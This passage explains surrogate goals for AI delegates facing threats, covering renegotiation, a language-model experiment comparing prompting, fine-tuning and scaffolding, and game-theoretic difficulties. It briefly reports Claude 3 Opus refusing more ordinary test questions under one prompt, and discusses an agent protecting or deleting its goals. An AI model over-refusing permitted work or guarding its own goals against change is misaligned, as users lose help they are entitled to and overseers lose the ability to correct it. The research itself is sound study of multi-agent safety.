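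*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes a different approach, called renegotiation. Each side keeps its original strategy but adds a fallback that applies only if their demands clash and both have agreed to use fallbacks. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which two AI agents bargain over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, while the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, they make the same demands and still fight for control when those clash, but without the device, so the conflict is much less destructive.

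This approach requires each side to verify how the other would have behaved without the fallback. Each must also believe that opponents who decline to renegotiate won't bargain harder against those who accept. The approach doesn't rely on delegates playing similar games in similar ways.

Even a guaranteed improvement on the original instructions might not be the best choice available. Oesterheld has called this a gap in the justification for surrogate goals. For example, Bob might do better with an agent that refuses all threats than with one that has a surrogate goal. But a surrogate goal doesn't make the threatener worse off, so the threatener has less reason to punish Bob for adopting one.

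### An experiment with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could treat a surrogate threat like the real one. They used GPT-4 to draft 101 scenarios, then selected and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, ScamCo threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending $100 baking pineapple pizzas.

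The researchers compared four methods:

- **Prompting.** They explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning.** They trained a model further on examples, so that it would answer surrogate threats as it had answered real ones.
- **Three-step scaffolding.** A program asked the model whether a text contained a surrogate threat, then asked it to translate any such threat into the real one it stood for. It then asked the model to respond to the translation. Each request started a new conversation, so the final answer couldn't depend on knowing that the original threat was harmless.
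- **Scaffolding with a trained translator.** The steps were the same, but the researchers had fine-tuned the model that translated the threats.

The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all now several generations old. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. In the main fine-tuning experiments, they trained it on 69 scenarios and tested it on the other 32.

In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, so responding to both kinds of threat in the same way would have been trivial. Others gave in to pointless threats about as often as to real ones. The researchers therefore instructed the models to give in to highly effective threats and ignore silly ones. This means the experiment tested how well each method copied a chosen pattern of behaviour. It didn't measure how often models would give in without those instructions.

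The researchers asked for 20 answers to each scenario and counted how often the model gave in. For each method, they compared how often it gave in to the surrogate threat with how often it had originally given in to the real threat, and averaged the squared difference between the two rates. An average of 0.001 corresponds to a typical gap of about 3 percentage points.

Without a correction, random variation would inflate this error. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of giving in to either threat. With 20 answers to each, the squared difference between the observed rates would still average 0.025, which corresponds to a gap of about 16 percentage points. The researchers subtracted an estimate of this random variation, so their estimates of the error could fall below zero even though the true error can't.

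Fine-tuning matched the intended responses best, with scaffolding a close second, and both did far better than a simple prompt. The trained translator wasn't necessary to beat the prompt. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on its own answers worked better than fine-tuning it on answers from the more powerful GPT-4. With scaffolding, GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable answers.

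The methods differed more in their side effects. The researchers wanted the agent to try to prevent money from being burned only when somebody threatened to burn it. They wrote 1,216 scenarios without such a threat in which an agent could prevent money from burning, for example in a bush fire or an art installation, and measured how much each method changed the agent's choices.

| Method | Match with intended responses | Change in other decisions about burning money | Effect on ability tests |
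|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much the worst | A little over 5 points with written reasoning, over 10 without | Large drop for some models |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points | Little or none |
| Scaffolding | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model | Little or none |

The ability tests covered general knowledge, mathematics and programming. With the simple prompt, Claude 3 Opus did much worse on some tests, apparently because it refused more questions, while GPT-4's scores didn't fall. The simple prompt also lowered a few models' scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Scaffolding and fine-tuning barely changed responses to real threats and generally did well on pointless threats. The simple prompt was inconsistent.

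Scaffolding has few side effects because, if the first step finds no surrogate threat, the model answers the original text as it normally would. But the method depends on that first step working, and a real opponent might try to fool it by wording a trivial threat so that the system translates it into a serious one.

The experiment had no such opponent. The threats were fixed texts, so nobody had to decide whether to threaten the true goal or the surrogate. The agent could only give in or refuse, while a real business might run its own advertisements or call the police. It isn't obvious what would correspond to running advertisements when the threat is to burn money. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future tests could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

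### Proving that the goal is real

The experiment showed that an agent can act as if it had a surrogate goal, but a threatener must also believe that it will. Suppose a delegate gives in half the time to threats that it takes seriously, and always refuses surrogate threats if its surrogate goal is fake. In Clifton's game, the threatener should switch to the surrogate only if it is more than 98.5% sure that the goal is real. The threshold is this high because switching saves the threatener only 0.1 when a threat fails, and a surrogate threat always fails if the goal is fake.

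The principal could compensate the threatener for this risk by choosing a surrogate that reduces what the threatener loses by carrying out the threat. If that loss were only 1 instead of 1.9, the threatener would need to be about 83% sure. But threats are more tempting to make when the threatener loses less by carrying them out.

Behaviour is a poor way to prove that a surrogate goal is real. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann notes that we usually learn what agents value by watching what they do. Someone who constantly avoids danger, for example, clearly wants to live. But a good surrogate goal shouldn't affect behaviour unless there is a threat, so until then an observer sees no evidence of it. An agent could waste some resources pursuing the goal to show that it is real, but this would defeat part of the goal's purpose.

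AI systems might be able to offer better evidence. A threatener could inspect the delegate's code or run a faithful simulation of it. Clifton suggests a zero-knowledge proof, which is a mathematical way to prove a statement without revealing anything else. The delegate could use one to prove that it has the goal without revealing whether it would give in to a particular threat. Nobody has shown how to do this for a language model, whose goals aren't written in its code.

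If the threatener doesn't believe the delegate has the surrogate goal, it threatens the true goal, as it would have without a surrogate. The delegate still cares about the true goal and responds as before. So an unconvincing surrogate goal may be useless, but it needn't make things worse if the principal hasn't otherwise changed how the delegate bargains.

### Keeping the delegate equally willing to give in

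Once a threat is harmless, the principal wants the delegate to refuse it. In Clifton's table, the target's true payoff is −5 if the delegate gives in to a surrogate threat and 0 if it refuses. But if the threatener expects more refusals, it will go back to threatening the true goal.

The delegate must give in to surrogate threats almost as often as to real ones. Suppose it gives in to real threats 50% of the time, and the threatener loses 1.9 by carrying out a surrogate threat. The threatener then prefers the surrogate only if the delegate gives in to surrogate threats at least 49.3% of the time. If that rate fell to 47%, the threatener's loss would have to be no more than about 1.6. A 3-point gap, which would count as a small error in the language-model experiment, could therefore be enough to make the threatener target the true goal instead.

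A low average error can also hide a serious failure in one scenario. An average squared error of 0.001 over 101 scenarios could come from a gap of 3 points in every scenario, or from a gap of 32 points in one and a perfect match in the other 100.

Scaffolding addresses this problem by hiding the surrogate from the model that makes the final decision, but the principal still knows about it. Bob may see that Alice is only threatening to burn her own money and order his agent to refuse. This is the reverse of the earlier danger that a principal would order a firm delegate to give in.

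The surrogate goal could also make a delegate more aggressive in other negotiations, much as insurance can make drivers less careful. Suppose the delegate demands 60% of a prize because it expects any conflict to be harmless, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known that the other side would ignore the surrogate goal. If the other side does ignore it, the higher demand makes a real conflict more likely.

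As a remedy, the Center on Long-Term Risk discusses adopting the surrogate goal before making any other decisions about bargaining, so that the agent choosing the demands cares about the surrogate threats those demands might provoke. This seems sensible, but people will make many decisions about an AI system before they give it a surrogate goal, and their plan to give it one could influence those decisions. Researchers haven't settled how much of this influence is acceptable.

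### Attracting more threats

A surrogate can attract threats if it is easier or safer to harm than the true goal. Baumann points out that death threats are illegal, while threatening to make a platinum sphere might not be. In Clifton's game, a threatener who loses 2 by carrying out a threat benefits from making one when the chance of the delegate giving in is above 28.6%. Reducing that loss to 1.9 lowers the threshold only to 27.5%. A real surrogate might have to reduce the loss much more to attract threats.

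This is partly because the principal doesn't know exactly what each threatener would lose. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this problem, including losses such as damage to the threatener's reputation. A threatener who would lose 1 by harming the true goal won't target a surrogate instead if harming it would mean losing 1.9. The principal can choose a surrogate that the threatener would lose less by harming, but that makes extortion more profitable.

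Suppose a third of threateners would lose 1 by harming the true goal, a third would lose 2 and a third would lose 3. The delegate gives in a quarter of the time. Without a surrogate, only the first group finds threats worthwhile. Now suppose the principal adopts a surrogate that any threatener can harm at a loss of 0.9, and all of them believe in it. All three groups now make threats, but only against the surrogate.

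| | No surrogate | Surrogate costing 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of threateners who make a threat | One third | All |
| Average amount handed over, per threatener | 0.42 | 1.25 |
| Average damage to the true goal, per threatener | 2.5 | 0 |
| Target's average total loss, per threatener | 2.92 | 1.25 |

With the surrogate goal, the target faces three times as many threats but loses less than half as much. However, it hands over three times as much, and the threateners may use those resources to do harm elsewhere. If most threateners had been unable to profit before, or if the original threat did less damage, the surrogate could leave the target worse off.

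A surrogate that closely resembles the true goal can limit this problem. Burning money works well here because Alice has to burn the same number of dollars she would have spent on advertisements, even if advertising prices change. The match isn't perfect, since Bob might sue her over a dishonest advertisement but couldn't sue her for burning her own money.

A surrogate goal is harder to match to a threat that frightens several people. A death threat, for example, may frighten the victim's whole family. If each relative has a different surrogate goal, threatening to make one sphere frightens only one of them, so the extortionist may prefer the death threat. The relatives could all choose the same sphere, but unrelated people with partly overlapping goals would have trouble coordinating, and some might gain by choosing differently.

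A threatener could also combine the two threats to put more pressure on the target. Baumann suggests a surrogate goal without an upper limit, so that the agent dislikes larger spheres more. A threatener who wants more pressure can then threaten to make a larger sphere instead of adding a threat to kill.

### Surrogates for surrogates

Once Bob's agent cares about burning money, it has a reason to protect that goal too. It could adopt a second surrogate, then a third to protect the second. Each one would have to make the threatener's loss from a threat slightly smaller. If the reduction were 5% each time, as in Clifton's table, the loss would fall from 2 to about 0.7 after 20 rounds. Threats would then be worthwhile if the delegate had more than about a 12.5% chance of giving in, so the principal would probably hand over more of its resources.

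Eliezer Yudkowsky, who independently had a similar idea, considered this a reason to reject it. The agent might also delete the surrogate goal so that nobody could threaten it. Baumann replies that the agent could commit itself to keeping its new goals, perhaps by caring about keeping them for its own sake. This could cause trouble if the agent later had a good reason to change them.

Another answer is to make the surrogate part of the agent's policy instead of its values. Under updateless decision theory, an agent follows whatever policy would have been best to choose at the outset. If that policy is to respond to certain harmless threats as if they were real, the agent can do so without wanting to prevent platinum spheres. Scaffolding is a cruder way to get a similar result. The model that gives the final answer is never told that it should mind burning money, so it has no new goal to protect.

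### Threateners who want the harm itself

Oesterheld and colleagues define a threat as an announcement of harm that the threatener would "otherwise not be interested in" doing. Surrogate goals can help even if the threatener gets some benefit from the harm. Suppose Alice's advertisements would bring her $30 in new business. Carrying out her threat would then cost her only $70, so if the agent minded her burning $69 as much as it minded the advertisements, she would prefer to burn the money.

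If the advertisements would bring her $150, she gains $50 by running them, and no amount of burnt money is an attractive substitute. Schelling would call her announcement a warning. Bob could offer her more than $50 to stop, but a surrogate goal can't help him.

Spite creates the same difficulty. If Clifton's threatener gains 0.5 units from hurting the target, it loses 1.5 instead of 2 by carrying out the threat. A surrogate can still deflect the threat if the threatener loses only 1.4 by carrying out the surrogate threat instead. But the more spiteful threatener in the earlier example gains 1 by carrying out the threat. To deflect that threat, the target would have to make sure the threatener gained more than 1 whenever the delegate refused, which would reward people for threatening the target.

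Some threateners need to cause the particular harm they threaten. A government that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project wants the project to stop, and burning its own money instead would not make it any safer.
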